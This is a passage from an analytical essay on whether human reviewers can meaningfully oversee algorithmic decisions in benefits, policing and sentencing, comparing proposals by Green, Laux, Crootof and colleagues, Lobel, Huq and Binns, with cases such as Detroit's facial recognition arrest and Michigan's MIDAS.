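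Blame did eventually reach the institution. Williams sued the city, the police chief and the detective, and the settlement of June 2024 requires independent evidence before an arrest, training for officers and an audit of warrants since 2017 that were based on facial recognition. Williams had originally demanded that the department stop using the technology, but the settlement did not require this. He could sue over the software only because he knew it had been used. He told CBS News that he found out when detectives said the computer had got it wrong.

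### Would better reviewers solve it?

Green's argument about false assurance weakens if reviewers are good at catching errors, but Elish's argument depends less on their accuracy because it concerns who is blamed for the errors that remain.

Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 honest claimants in a month and the benefits officer clears 90 of them. The office can fairly say that the arrangement works. The other ten lose their payments, and each of those decisions has her name on it, although the software made the original mistake. Her skill may even make her position worse. If reviewers rarely caught errors, a journalist might ask why the office relied on them, but if they usually do, a miss looks like a personal lapse. Similarly, Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but she still thinks pilots take too much of the blame when it goes wrong.

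The argument holds only for errors that a competent reviewer in the same position would also have missed. An officer who clears 90 cases because she has enough time and information has more control than one who clears 20, and it is fairer to blame her for missing something obvious. An office would have to examine the missed errors to find out whether a competent reviewer would have caught them, because good average performance does not show this.

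### Does the idea excuse careless operators?

Elish accepts that operators can be at fault. She writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She complains that the operators' mistakes draw attention away from everyone else's. But she doesn't say how little control someone must have before blame becomes unfair. Almost every employee works with limited control, so anyone who makes a mistake with a machine could claim to be a moral crumple zone.

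Two questions can separate the cases: what would a competent person have done with the same information, time and authority, and who set those limits? In Detroit, the detective was at fault because a competent detective would have told the prosecutor that the witness had not seen the theft. The department's leaders were also at fault because they had introduced the software without rules, and neither party's fault reduces the other's.

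The first question is harder for Air France 447. Elish admits that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that years of watching automation had worn down the skills they needed. They fell far short of the pilots that airlines assume they employ, but may have done about as well as one should expect from pilots who had flown with as much automation. The same problem arises with reviewers. An officer with 200 files a day might do no worse than any colleague would in her position and still fall far short of what lawmakers imagined. If she knows that she cannot read the files and signs anyway, she is partly responsible for the result, although she might lose her job for refusing.

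## The proposal to replace individual review with institutional oversight

An officer with 200 files a day cannot change the conditions that make her review useless. Green's proposal for institutional oversight would make her agency answer for those conditions before it starts using the software. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision would first write a report justifying the plan. It would then publish the report, and could not use the algorithm until the public, or a body accountable to the public, approved.

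Under Green's proposal, agencies could rely on human review only if they had evidence that it works. He does not want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone, but he also thinks it unwise to reject algorithms altogether.

### What the agency must justify

Green wants governments to rule out some uses from the start by drawing red lines around those that violate basic rights, however accurate the software is. His examples are police facial recognition and predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Where to draw these lines is politically contested. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked it to draw red lines around five kinds of system. The Commission's proposal banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of the others as "high-risk".

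If no red line applies, the agency has to look at the decision itself. Algorithms apply rules fixed in advance, so Green thinks they suit decisions that follow such rules, such as whether a claimant has paid contributions for long enough. They are less suited to decisions in which an official has to weigh conflicting aims in a case that nobody could have classified beforehand, such as whether a family crisis excuses a late form.

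Green would also require the agency to show that the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust whether or not the staff trust it. Tests on the task at hand must show that its predictions are accurate and fair. It must also predict the right thing, since a score built on arrests partly measures where the police patrol. Outsiders must be able to examine its code, its training data and how its makers developed it. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher. COMPAS, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court described it, would have failed to meet these requirements.

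Green combines the need for discretion and the algorithm's trustworthiness in a table. He gives no examples in the cells, so the ones in italics are only illustrations.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. *Matching wages to tax records with software that confuses people who share a name.* | People decide alone. *Sentencing, where the only available risk score is secret and untested in the state.* |
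| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so. *Working out a pension from contribution records with tested, published software.* | People decide, with help from the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. *Bail, where a well-tested tool predicts whether the defendant will miss court.* |

Green treats the cells as the ends of a spectrum. In the two mixed cells, people decide alone until evidence shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. In the pension case, he would allow a reviewer to supervise but warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In this respect, his proposal is more permissive than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies regardless of how good the software is.

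Where a decision falls in the table depends heavily on how the agency describes it. The benefits office could say that spotting fraud is a pure prediction problem, which would put its software in the left-hand column. The man whose payments stopped would say that the decision was about his livelihood and that someone should have weighed his hardship, which would put it in the right-hand column. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the table gives no way to decide between them, which is a good reason not to let the agency choose alone.

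If there is a role for both people and software, Green would require the agency to show that its staff can oversee the software and that the two together decide better than the staff did before. He wants experiments before launch, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and monitoring afterwards. In 2022 he reported that no policy required such experiments. He would presume that human review does not work until an agency proves otherwise.

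Green's scheme also affects who takes the blame. Leaders who introduce a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it could not blame those staff when oversight fails. He doesn't excuse reviewers completely, but discussion of blame after a failure would start with the decision to adopt the system.

### Who approves

For cities, Green borrows from the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants to use a surveillance technology must give the City Council a report on how it would use and govern the technology and on the likely effects. The report is public, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, an American campaign group, a department also needs approval to use an existing tool in a new way.

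For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the notice-and-comment procedure that American agencies follow when they make regulations. The agency announces its proposal, invites public comments, considers them and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts can review whether the agency did respond to the comments.

The two models differ more than Green suggests. In Cambridge, an elected council can refuse approval, but under notice-and-comment the agency hears objections and then makes the rule itself. It could adopt an algorithm that most commenters opposed if its reasons satisfied a court. That falls short of the approval Green's second stage calls for, unless lawmakers give the final decision to someone else.

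### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who later co-wrote *Automation bias in the AI Act*, agrees with Green that the problem is one of institutional design, but focuses more on the overseers themselves. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, he proposed "institutionalised distrust", an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democracy partly because its elections, courts and separation of powers build in distrust of the powerful.

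Laux separates people who can affect a decision as it is made, like the benefits officer, from people who can only correct it later, like an auditor. Either may lack the skill for the job or have bad incentives. The officer may be short of time, and the auditor may go easy on a company that he hopes will hire him again. Laux proposes six principles:

- justification: the institution gives reasons for using the system and shows that its overseers are competent;
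- periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none depends on one client;
- collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bias or motives count for less;
- limited competence of institutions: overseers check one another, and none can take over the whole task;
- justiciability and accountability: people affected can complain, appeal or go to court;
- transparency: the public can see how the oversight works and how well overseers did in tests.

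The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every few years stays independent but has less time to learn how a system works. Laux also doubts that requiring two people to confirm a biometric match, as the AI Act does, improves judgement, because he thinks pooling judgements almost always takes at least three people. He expects his principles to improve incentives more than competence, so an office could follow all six and still have an honest, unhurried officer who cannot spot the software's mistakes.

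Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but thinks tests can show less about fairness than about safety. People agree that fewer deaths are better, so tests can show whether a reviewer makes a machine safer. They agree much less about what a fair decision is. Suppose the benefits office compares its officers' rulings with those of an expert panel and finds that they match nine times in ten. This would show that the officers share the panel's idea of fairness, but claimants may have a different one. Laux warns that a written justification can make such a result look more certain than it is.

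### Impact assessments

Governments have already adopted parts of this proposal, as Canada has with its directive. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies and some private deployers to assess, before first using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system.

Green welcomes such assessments as a check on whether an algorithm is trustworthy. In his view, the versions he reviewed, including Canada's directive and the EU's 2021 proposal, left out the rest of his scheme. They set few or no red lines and required no check of whether the decision suited an algorithm, no tests of reviewers and no public approval. The final Article 27 goes somewhat further, because the office must consider its reviewers in advance. But describing the officer's role is easy and does not show that she catches errors.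 As in Canada, the organisation that wants the system also writes the assessment.

### What surveillance ordinances achieved

The best evidence on Green's second stage comes from laws like the one in Cambridge. American campaigners call them Community Control Over Police Surveillance laws, and *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023) counts more than 20 places that have one. According to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, most of them require an impact report and a use policy for each new technology, and approval by an elected body.

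Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found some form of active oversight in 50 to 60% of the places she studied, on average two and a half years after the law passed. Seven were active, four were not, and Cambridge had reached the reporting stage and was working on its first round of approvals. The inactive places tended to be small, and Fidler suggests they may have had little to review. She thought the laws showed promise, but fewer than half dealt with the secrecy agreements that vendors often demand, and only three banned them. Without such a ban, a council may have to vote on a tool it cannot examine, which would not meet Green's requirement that outsiders can inspect the algorithm.

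Evidence from four cities is less encouraging. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, a draft of *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, Southerland used public records and interviews to study how the laws worked in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. By September 2021, Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none that it had reviewed. Berkeley's police oversight commission had approved all four technologies that came before it. The city justified one of them, GPS trackers, by saying they helped catch bicycle thieves, but it gave no figures.

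San Francisco police listed 44 surveillance technologies, but nearly two years after the law passed, only two had an approved policy. The police could keep using the other 42 in the meantime. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* adds that the police worked with private businesses to watch protests without the approval the law required.

The people who were supposed to check the police also had little time or power. In Seattle, an unpaid working group had to look for errors in 353 pages of documents on number plate readers for police patrols. The plate readers scanned about 37,000 plates in one 24-hour period. The group asked the city to delete the data after 45 days instead of 90, and to limit its use to criminal investigations. The city limited access to specific criminal investigations but kept the 90 days. In Oakland, the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time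 staff to get information from city departments, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). When the police failed to audit their plate readers, the commission recommended a two-year ban, and the privacy advocate Brian Hofer sued the city to enforce the law. The police kept using the readers during the case.

In Seattle, an average of only nine people commented on each of 17 technologies. The city's review found that most participants were white and did not live in the neighbourhoods most exposed to surveillance. This is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on public approval, because the people a bad system would harm most may be the least likely to take part.

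Yet the laws did stop some surveillance. Oakland's commission discovered that a crime analysis tool it was reviewing could also be used for predictive policing. The city banned predictive policing and biometric surveillance in January 2021. Seattle residents learned that their transport department had been tracking cars and people through their wireless devices. Restore the Fourth reports that police in Somerville, next door to Cambridge, withdrew requests for plate readers and video analysis software after councillors pushed back. Reviewers of individual matches could not have done any of this, because they have no power to reject the software.

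These cities may also show the laws at their best. Research published by Lawfare found that where similar proposals stalled, powerful mayors had objected and the police had close ties to lawmakers. A council with such ties would probably approve most police requests if it had to vote on them.

The evidence applies imperfectly to benefits or sentencing. Most of the tools in these reviews were cameras, trackers and plate readers, and most were already in use, which makes them harder to refuse. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) noted that most American technology legislation failed to manage automated decision systems. These ordinances also did not require the experiments on staff that Green puts in his first stage, so they test whether councils and volunteers can control an agency, but not whether those groups could do so with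 better evidence.

### Could approval give false assurance too?

Green's argument against review requirements can also apply to his own proposal. Suppose lawmakers accept a doubtful algorithm because a council will examine it. If the council lacks the time and expertise to find the flaws, the algorithm goes into use with them, and the agency can cite the council's vote to defend it.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that opposes police surveillance, argues that hearings and votes under surveillance ordinances let the police claim public support while still setting the agenda. Southerland accepts that a formal process can add legitimacy to a bad tool and make complaints easier to dismiss, but still thinks the laws are worth using. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends them because they let a community refuse a technology outright. Both sides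 could be right about different cities. In a city that never uses its power to refuse, that power gives little protection and gives the police a better defence than they had before.

Approval could also move the moral crumple zone to the council instead of removing it. Agency leaders would have to sign their justification, as Green wants, but after a failure they could say that the council had read the report and voted for the system. A part-time councillor who had relied on a summary of the 353-page report would then be in much the same position as the officer with 200 files.

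There is still a reason to expect an institution to do better than a reviewer. The officer sees one file at a time, and nobody tells her which of the software's scores are wrong. A council can ask for the results of a test on files where the right answer is known. If the officers clear only 20 of every 100 honest claimants whom the software flags, the test will show it. Councillors can understand that figure without being good at spotting fraud, but someone has to run the test honestly, and the councillors have to be willing to act on a bad result.

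Most agencies would find the testing hard. A national benefits office could run an experiment with a few hundred staff, but a small town with three officers could learn little from testing its own. It might borrow another town's results, though Green cites evidence that people respond to algorithms differently depending on how their workplace introduces them. He would answer that an agency that cannot justify an algorithm should do without it. That is consistent, but it would leave small agencies with unaided human decisions, which his scheme would allow to continue untested.

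Green's proposal does not yet meet his own standard of evidence. He gave examples of procedures that could deliver public approval, but no evidence that they lead agencies to adopt better algorithms. The later record from the ordinances doesn't provide that evidence either. Southerland could not tell how often the police had dropped a plan because they expected a refusal, so an absence of rejections may mean a weak council or cautious police. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of a council, just as the number of overrides is a poor measure of a reviewer. A better study would compare similar agencies with and without an approval process and check how often the systems they adopted were wrong.

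If Green applied his rule strictly and presumed that approval does not work until someone proves it does, he would have no safeguard left to offer and would have to oppose high-stakes algorithms altogether, which he does not want to do. He could defend approval more modestly, as an extra point at which someone can say no. The demand for tests before launch is easier to defend, because tests would expose a useless review process even if nobody came to the public meeting, as long as someone other than the agency checked the results.

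## Proposals to redesign the whole process or to remove the reviewer

The tests Green wants before launch could show an agency that its reviewers miss most of the software's errors. The agency could then redesign the work so that a reviewer has a fair chance of succeeding, or let the software decide alone. Legal scholars have argued for each course. Like Green, they complain that lawmakers add a person to an automated process without asking what that person can do there.

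### The MABA-MABA trap

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the things machines do better, such as routine, repetitive work, and the things humans do better, such as improvising. The American defence department was still using a version of the list in 1987. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that a process combining a person and a machine will have the strengths of both.

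The lists of what software and people each do well may be right item by item. Benefits software can compare thousands of tax records in a second, and an officer can understand a letter about a family crisis. But adding her to the software changes her job. She used to work through claims, and now she watches for occasional mistakes in output that is usually right, which takes sustained attention that people are bad at. The software also sets the pace, so she may have no time to read the letter. And if she overrides the software's score in one file but not in a similar one, the office loses the consistency it bought the software for.

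Handovers introduce new errors. According to the list, an automated car should pass control to the driver when it meets something strange in the road. American regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash, too late for any driver to improvise.

Even sensible distrust of the machine can backfire. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Its captain had found the new navigation system unreliable, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the print was so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version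 of the system on its destroyers.

Combinations of people and machines can also work very well. In an online chess tournament in 2005, as Jones recounts in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), two amateurs with computers beat the supercomputer Hydra and several teams of grandmasters. The former world champion Garry Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for working with the machines. Experiments can show how often people and AI together beat either alone, but no one could have predicted the chess result or the collision from a list of the separate strengths of people and machines.

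### Jones and the ironies of automation law

In Bainbridge's "ironies", an engineer automates the easy parts of a job and leaves the operator with the hard parts and the breakdowns. As the automation becomes more reliable, the operator gets less practice and needs more training. Jones thinks lawmakers make a similar mistake when they respond to a problem by simply inserting or removing a person, which leaves them further from their goal.

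Jones's oldest example of removing a person is from American railways. Workers were dying and losing limbs while joining freight cars by hand, so in 1893 Congress required automatic couplers. In 1894 one railway employee in 428 was killed and one in 33 injured. Once the railways had complied, the death rate was about a fifth higher, at one in 357, and the injury rate was nearly three quarters higher, at one in 19. Jones blames lawmakers who automated one task without looking at how workers dealt with the cars and each other. Safety improved after later laws set standards for equipment, practices and inspection, and railways began safety programmes.

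We can't tell from two sets of figures whether the couplers caused the rise, because traffic may have grown or railways may have counted injuries more carefully. But the figures do show that automating a dangerous task was not enough to make the job safer.

Jones proposes seven principles for anyone introducing automation. They include finding and correcting errors, testing for discrimination, and comparing the person with the machine before moving a task from one to the other.

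### Nine reasons to involve a person

Crootof and colleagues think a regulator should first decide what purpose the human in the loop should serve. They define a human in the loop as anyone who can affect a particular decision, including someone who only watches and may step in, and they identify nine roles such a person might play.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
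| Corrective | fix errors, bias, or advice that doesn't fit the case | a doctor sets aside a risk score that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them on religious grounds |
| Resilience | take over or stop the system when it fails | a pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | give reasons for the decision | an official explains why a prisoner will not get parole |
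| Dignitary | show respect by having a person decide about a person | a judge passes sentence, even if software predicts better |
| Accountability | answer for the result | a doctor remains responsible for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | show that somebody has done something about automation | an employee ticks a box that nobody reads |
| Friction | slow the system down | a trader must approve each high-speed trade |
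| "Warm body" | keep a job | a driver stays in a self-driving truck |
| Interface | connect the system and its users | a tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

They suspect that many people now in the loop are only stand-ins.

The corrective role is the one most people have in mind, and Michigan's unemployment agency shows why. Its MIDAS software accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to answer. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving staff. The cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement might not explain the whole gap, and even with it nearly half the accusations were false. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud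 finding.

One requirement can cover several of these roles at once. Suppose the law requires only that an officer confirm each decision to stop a benefit. To catch errors, she needs the power to change the result, but to explain the decision, she needs only to understand how the software reached it. An office could prepare her for just one of these jobs and still honestly claim to have followed the law.

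Some roles also conflict. Many American states require doctors to check an algorithm's score before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. Appriss, the company that makes the score, insists that it does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, which gives doctors a corrective role. Researchers worry that the score wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs. But a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing, so holding doctors accountable discourages them from correcting it.

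Crootof and colleagues think dignity might justify keeping judges central to sentencing even if an algorithm became better at predicting who would reoffend. A lawmaker who agreed would be accepting worse predictions for the sake of dignity, and should say so. Protecting jobs can also conflict with safety. If a union defends truck drivers as a safeguard when its real concern is employment, lawmakers may never consider better software, which could make the roads safer but put the drivers out of work.

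### Regulating the combined system

Crootof and colleagues advise regulators to state the human's role, study the setting, and then write rules for the person, machine and organisation together. They draw on human factors engineering, which fits equipment and tasks to what people can do.

Their most detailed example is the American rail regulator's rules for automatic train control. Designers must keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn her before she has to act, and tell her what the system has done and why. Displays must be close to the controls that affect them, and screens may use no more than seven colours. Companies must write down what they assume about human performance, so that others can compare the assumptions with experience. If that last rule applied to a benefits office that expected an officer to read 200 files a day, the office would have to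 record that figure, and an inspector could check it by watching her for a morning.

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator began requiring control rooms to follow modern human factors principles, and its design guidelines run to 563 pages. For some medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration requires tests showing that the intended users can operate them. Its guidance is less specific than the rail rules because the users and settings vary more. For example, a nurse may be using the device in a dark room or a moving ambulance.

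Two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found that the automated flight control system was flawed and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials inadequate. Boeing had also considered and rejected a warning light for the system. Better pilots might have coped with any one of these problems, but a rule aimed only at pilots would not have removed them.

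Crootof and colleagues call the rail, nuclear and medical rules successes, but they describe what the rules require, not how many accidents the rules prevented. They admit that all three come from fields where failure can kill and expert agencies regulate heavily. A train crash is also hard to miss, whereas a benefits office may never learn that it stopped payments to the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues doubt that comparable rules would be easy to write for protecting dignity or deciding what is fair.

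They also use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The draft required providers to design for human oversight but required users only to follow the instructions, so nobody was responsible for the whole process. The final Act's duties on deployers address part of this problem, though responsibility is still split between providers and deployers.

This advice is more neutral than Green's about which decisions to automate. Crootof and Price take no joint position on that question; she calls him a techno-utopian and he calls her a "progress-hating monster". An agency could follow every engineering lesson and still use software that Green would not have let it adopt. Crootof and Price accept that designing a process around a reviewer may not be worthwhile, and that audits, risk assessments or a right to contest decisions might serve the same purpose better.

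### Lobel's automation rights

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, draws a more radical conclusion from the weakness of reviewers. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would prohibit human intervention. She finds it perverse that lawmakers insist most on human involvement when the stakes are highest, since mistakes do the most harm there.

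Her main complaint is that critics count the errors of AI but not those of the people it would replace. She wants the two compared on six points: performance, how many people each can serve, how easy their decisions are to explain, how easy their failures are to trace, the prospects for improvement, and who is liable. This is a fair objection to Green's scheme, which would leave unaided officials in place without testing them. But she doesn't say how to weigh the six points. If software were more accurate than the officer but harder to explain, the office could not use her framework to decide whether to replace the officer.

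In 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill requiring human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Supporters had said it would protect both the state's 60,000 truckers and everyone on the road. Lobel approves of the veto because she thinks a driver's override could make the trucks less safe, and she wants lawmakers to deal with lost jobs separately, through measures such as retraining and social welfare. Like Crootof and colleagues, she wants lawmakers to be open about protecting jobs.

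Some of her evidence is weaker than her argument needs. She cites a federal figure that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error, but software would make its own errors, and some of those crashes might have happened anyway. She also points out that planes flying only 1,000 feet above one another must be on autopilot. Regulators do require automation there because it is more precise, but pilots remain in the cockpit in case it fails. Crootof and colleagues mention a closer precedent, a safeguard that stops pilots from overriding some automatic commands when there is too little time for a person to react.

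Lobel proposes both using software where it outperforms people and banning human review of its decisions, but these proposals need different evidence. Suppose benefits officers working alone get 15 files in 100 wrong, the software alone gets 10 wrong, and the two together get 8 wrong. The office should use the software, but removing the officers would add two errors per 100 files. Banning the reviewer makes sense only if she makes the software's decisions worse. Lobel included this condition in an earlier manuscript, quoted by Crootof and colleagues, which would keep people out where their involvement "would diminish the benefits of automation and risk error and bias".

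Several of her examples support only the first proposal. In one study she cites, algorithms helped child-welfare caseworkers, who still made the decisions. Another example is a proposal to automatically clear the records of people already entitled to have them cleared, which is easy to support because nobody loses by it. She also claims that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court found conflicting studies of COMPAS itself.

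Neither Lobel nor Crootof and colleagues knew of any law that required automation in this way or banned a person from the loop. The nearest precedents are older rules that limit discretion. For example, American mandatory sentencing laws were meant to make judges consistent, but later court decisions gave judges much of their discretion back.

### Huq on the right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, asks whether people have a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds: that people decide more accurately, that the person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines do not reason enough about the individual, and that automated decisions harm others. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.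 The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as asking for better decisions, whether by humans or machines.

Huq's proposal is more modest than Lobel's. It would let an agency keep its officers, but a claimant could not insist on one merely because the officer is human.

In statistics, a score is well calibrated if it matches what happens across a group. Of the claimants the software gives an 80% chance of fraud, about 80% should turn out to have committed it. If the office stops payments at that score, about one in five claimants with that score will be honest, even though the software is well calibrated. Huq presumably means more than this, since he wants the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination too. But a good tool can still be wrong about an individual, such as the man who shares his name with someone else.

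Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* defends a similar right but accepts that it is not a right to a correct decision. In its example, mostly wealthy parents appeal their children's school grades and officials wrongly raise some of them, so the appeals add errors. The essay therefore proposes that review cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

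The two kinds of review are more useful together. An audit of 1,000 files might find no mistaken identities if they are rare. But if someone reads the complaints, one from the man with the common name could show the office what to look for, and the office could then fix the matching for everyone.

### Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau on medicine

Human review may also disappear in practice without any law against it. According to Crootof and colleagues, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau foresee this danger in medicine. A doctor is negligent if her treatment falls below the standard of competent colleagues. If diagnostic software becomes good enough, following it will become the standard. A doctor who departs from it and turns out to be wrong will then be liable, so she will defer to it. As her skills fade, she will have another reason to defer. She will still be in the loop, but her review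 will be increasingly nominal.

For this to happen, the software has to outperform doctors reliably and courts have to treat its advice as the standard of care. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues thought that was some way off. Lobel welcomes the same legal mechanism and notes that existing duties of care already refer to state-of-the-art safety. She and the three authors disagree about whether more accurate diagnosis justifies losing the doctor's independent judgement.

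### What removal would depend on

Removing reviewers is justified only if the software keeps the advantage it had in the tests. Crootof and colleagues warned in 2023 that algorithms can fail after small changes in the task or setting. Newer systems may adapt better, but an office would still have to retest the software whenever benefit rules or tax records changed. A duty to automate would need to end if the results got worse.

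After ten years without officers, nobody in the office would know how to take over when the software failed, and there would also be no current human performance to compare the software with. Jones doubts that people can be removed from automated systems at all, because somebody still designs, maintains and repairs them. Keeping a small group of officers to decide a random sample of claims unaided would preserve both their skills and the comparison, though some of those decisions would be worse.

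In some fields nobody can measure which decisions were better. A biopsy can show whether software was right about a skin cancer, but if a judge jails a defendant because a tool predicts he will miss court, nobody finds out whether he would have come. Some decisions also have no correct answer to predict. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation favours what agencies can put into numbers, and so changes the decision itself. They think decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, although they accept that humans often review algorithms badly.

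Removing the reviewer leaves a benefits claimant with nobody to hear him. Lobel also opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, partly because she thinks such notices can feed irrational distrust. Without a notice, the claimant could have no reason to suspect the software. Lobel's case for accuracy does not require giving up either the reviewer or the notice. An office could let software make the first decision, tell claimants that it had, and keep a few officers with time to hear those who object.

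## The case for keeping individual human review

Defenders of individual review make several arguments, which do not all support the same arrangement. Some support having an officer check every file before a payment stops, and others support having an officer hear objections afterwards. A good answer to one argument may not answer the others.

### Better than no reviewer?

Green asks whether people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. A defender can reply that no safeguard is fully reliable, and that an office using fraud software should ask whether claimants are better off with an officer checking its output than without one. If she restores payments to 20 of every 100 honest people the software flags, and does little damage elsewhere, the office should keep her even though she misses the other 80. Defenders can point to Michigan, where fraud findings that involved staff were wrong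 much less often than fully automated ones, and to Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the child-welfare tool's errors.

Green does not want reviewers removed either. He objects to the earlier decision to allow the software because an officer would check it, when the alternatives were no software or better software. An office can therefore use the comparison to decide what to do with a system it already has, but not to justify acquiring one.

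Even for an existing system, individual review can be worse than the alternatives. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. Review also takes time from other work. Suppose an officer skims 200 files a day and saves one claimant from a wrong decision. If she could instead hear eight complaints a day and put four of them right, checking files is better than nothing but a poor use of her time.

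Often nobody has measured whether review works, so the office has to presume something. Green presumes that it does not work until someone proves otherwise. That is cautious when an office is deciding whether to buy software, but it would be reckless when the office is deciding whether to dismiss its reviewers, because claimants could lose a working protection without any evidence against it. An office could reasonably presume that review does not work when making the first decision and that it does when making the second.

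### Cases that no rule foresaw

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who has worked at Oxford and for the UK's data protection regulator, gives a philosophical reason for involving a person. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) starts from two maxims of Aristotle. The first is that like cases should be treated alike, which software does well, since it gives identical scores to claimants with identical entries. The second is that on some matters, including human behaviour, "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms". Legal philosophers have built on the second maxim an ideal of individual justice, under which an official should assess each person on their own circumstances, without relying on generalisations about similar people.

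Better software still does not judge people as individuals. A model represents each person as a list of features and gives everyone with the same list the same result. Engineers can add features until the groups are tiny, but each result still depends on what earlier people with those features did. Binns concludes that this is true even of models designed for "individual fairness", a technical standard under which similar people must get similar outcomes. He suggests that a human reviewer may be able to consider information the model never received and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways the model cannot.

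Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, has two objections to the idea that the office should record hardship and add it to the model. First, the data may never exist. Lenders, for example, may have no records of how people with low credit scores repay, because they did not lend to them. Second, records describe the world as it was, including its injustices. If a school marked girls down, no record contains the results a woman would have had at a fair school, so someone has to imagine them.

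The objection about missing data is less of a problem for a benefits office, which could ask every claimant about illness or bereavement and turn many exceptions into ordinary rules. That would leave the rare and new circumstances that nobody thought to ask about. Binns's argument depends on these cases, but there may not be many of them.

It is also unclear how much individual attention human officials give each case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees, which are flowcharts of a few questions, can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, most defendants are probably already getting something close to a rule. This doesn't refute Binns, because the flowcharts may fail in exactly the cases where a judge heard something unusual. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the judges in the mismatched cases had a reason or were just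 inconsistent.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. He also cautions that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that uneven use of human judgement may create new inequities. One officer might excuse a late form because of a family crisis while another would not, and a claimant who writes a good letter may do better than one who has the same troubles but writes badly.

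Critics can accept all of this. Green cites Binns for the view that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement, but concludes that people should make such decisions without an algorithm unless research shows that one helps. An officer who sees a high fraud score first may read the letter with suspicion. Individual justice is therefore a strong argument for having people make decisions, but a weaker one for having them review scores.

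For human review to help with unusual cases, an office would have to get those files to an officer who has time for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that welfare software should alert a person when income records conflict or a claimant's circumstances do not fit the criteria. It also warns that automated systems often cannot recognise cases they cannot handle. Nor can software detect an unusual fact that is missing from the file, and usually only the claimant knows that fact.

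### New facts on appeal

Suppose the man with two jobs under his name learns by letter that his payments will stop. He rings the office, says he has never worked for the second employer, and sends proof of his identity. The officer who takes the call only has to find out whether two people share a name, and she can do that even if the software predicts fraud better than she does.

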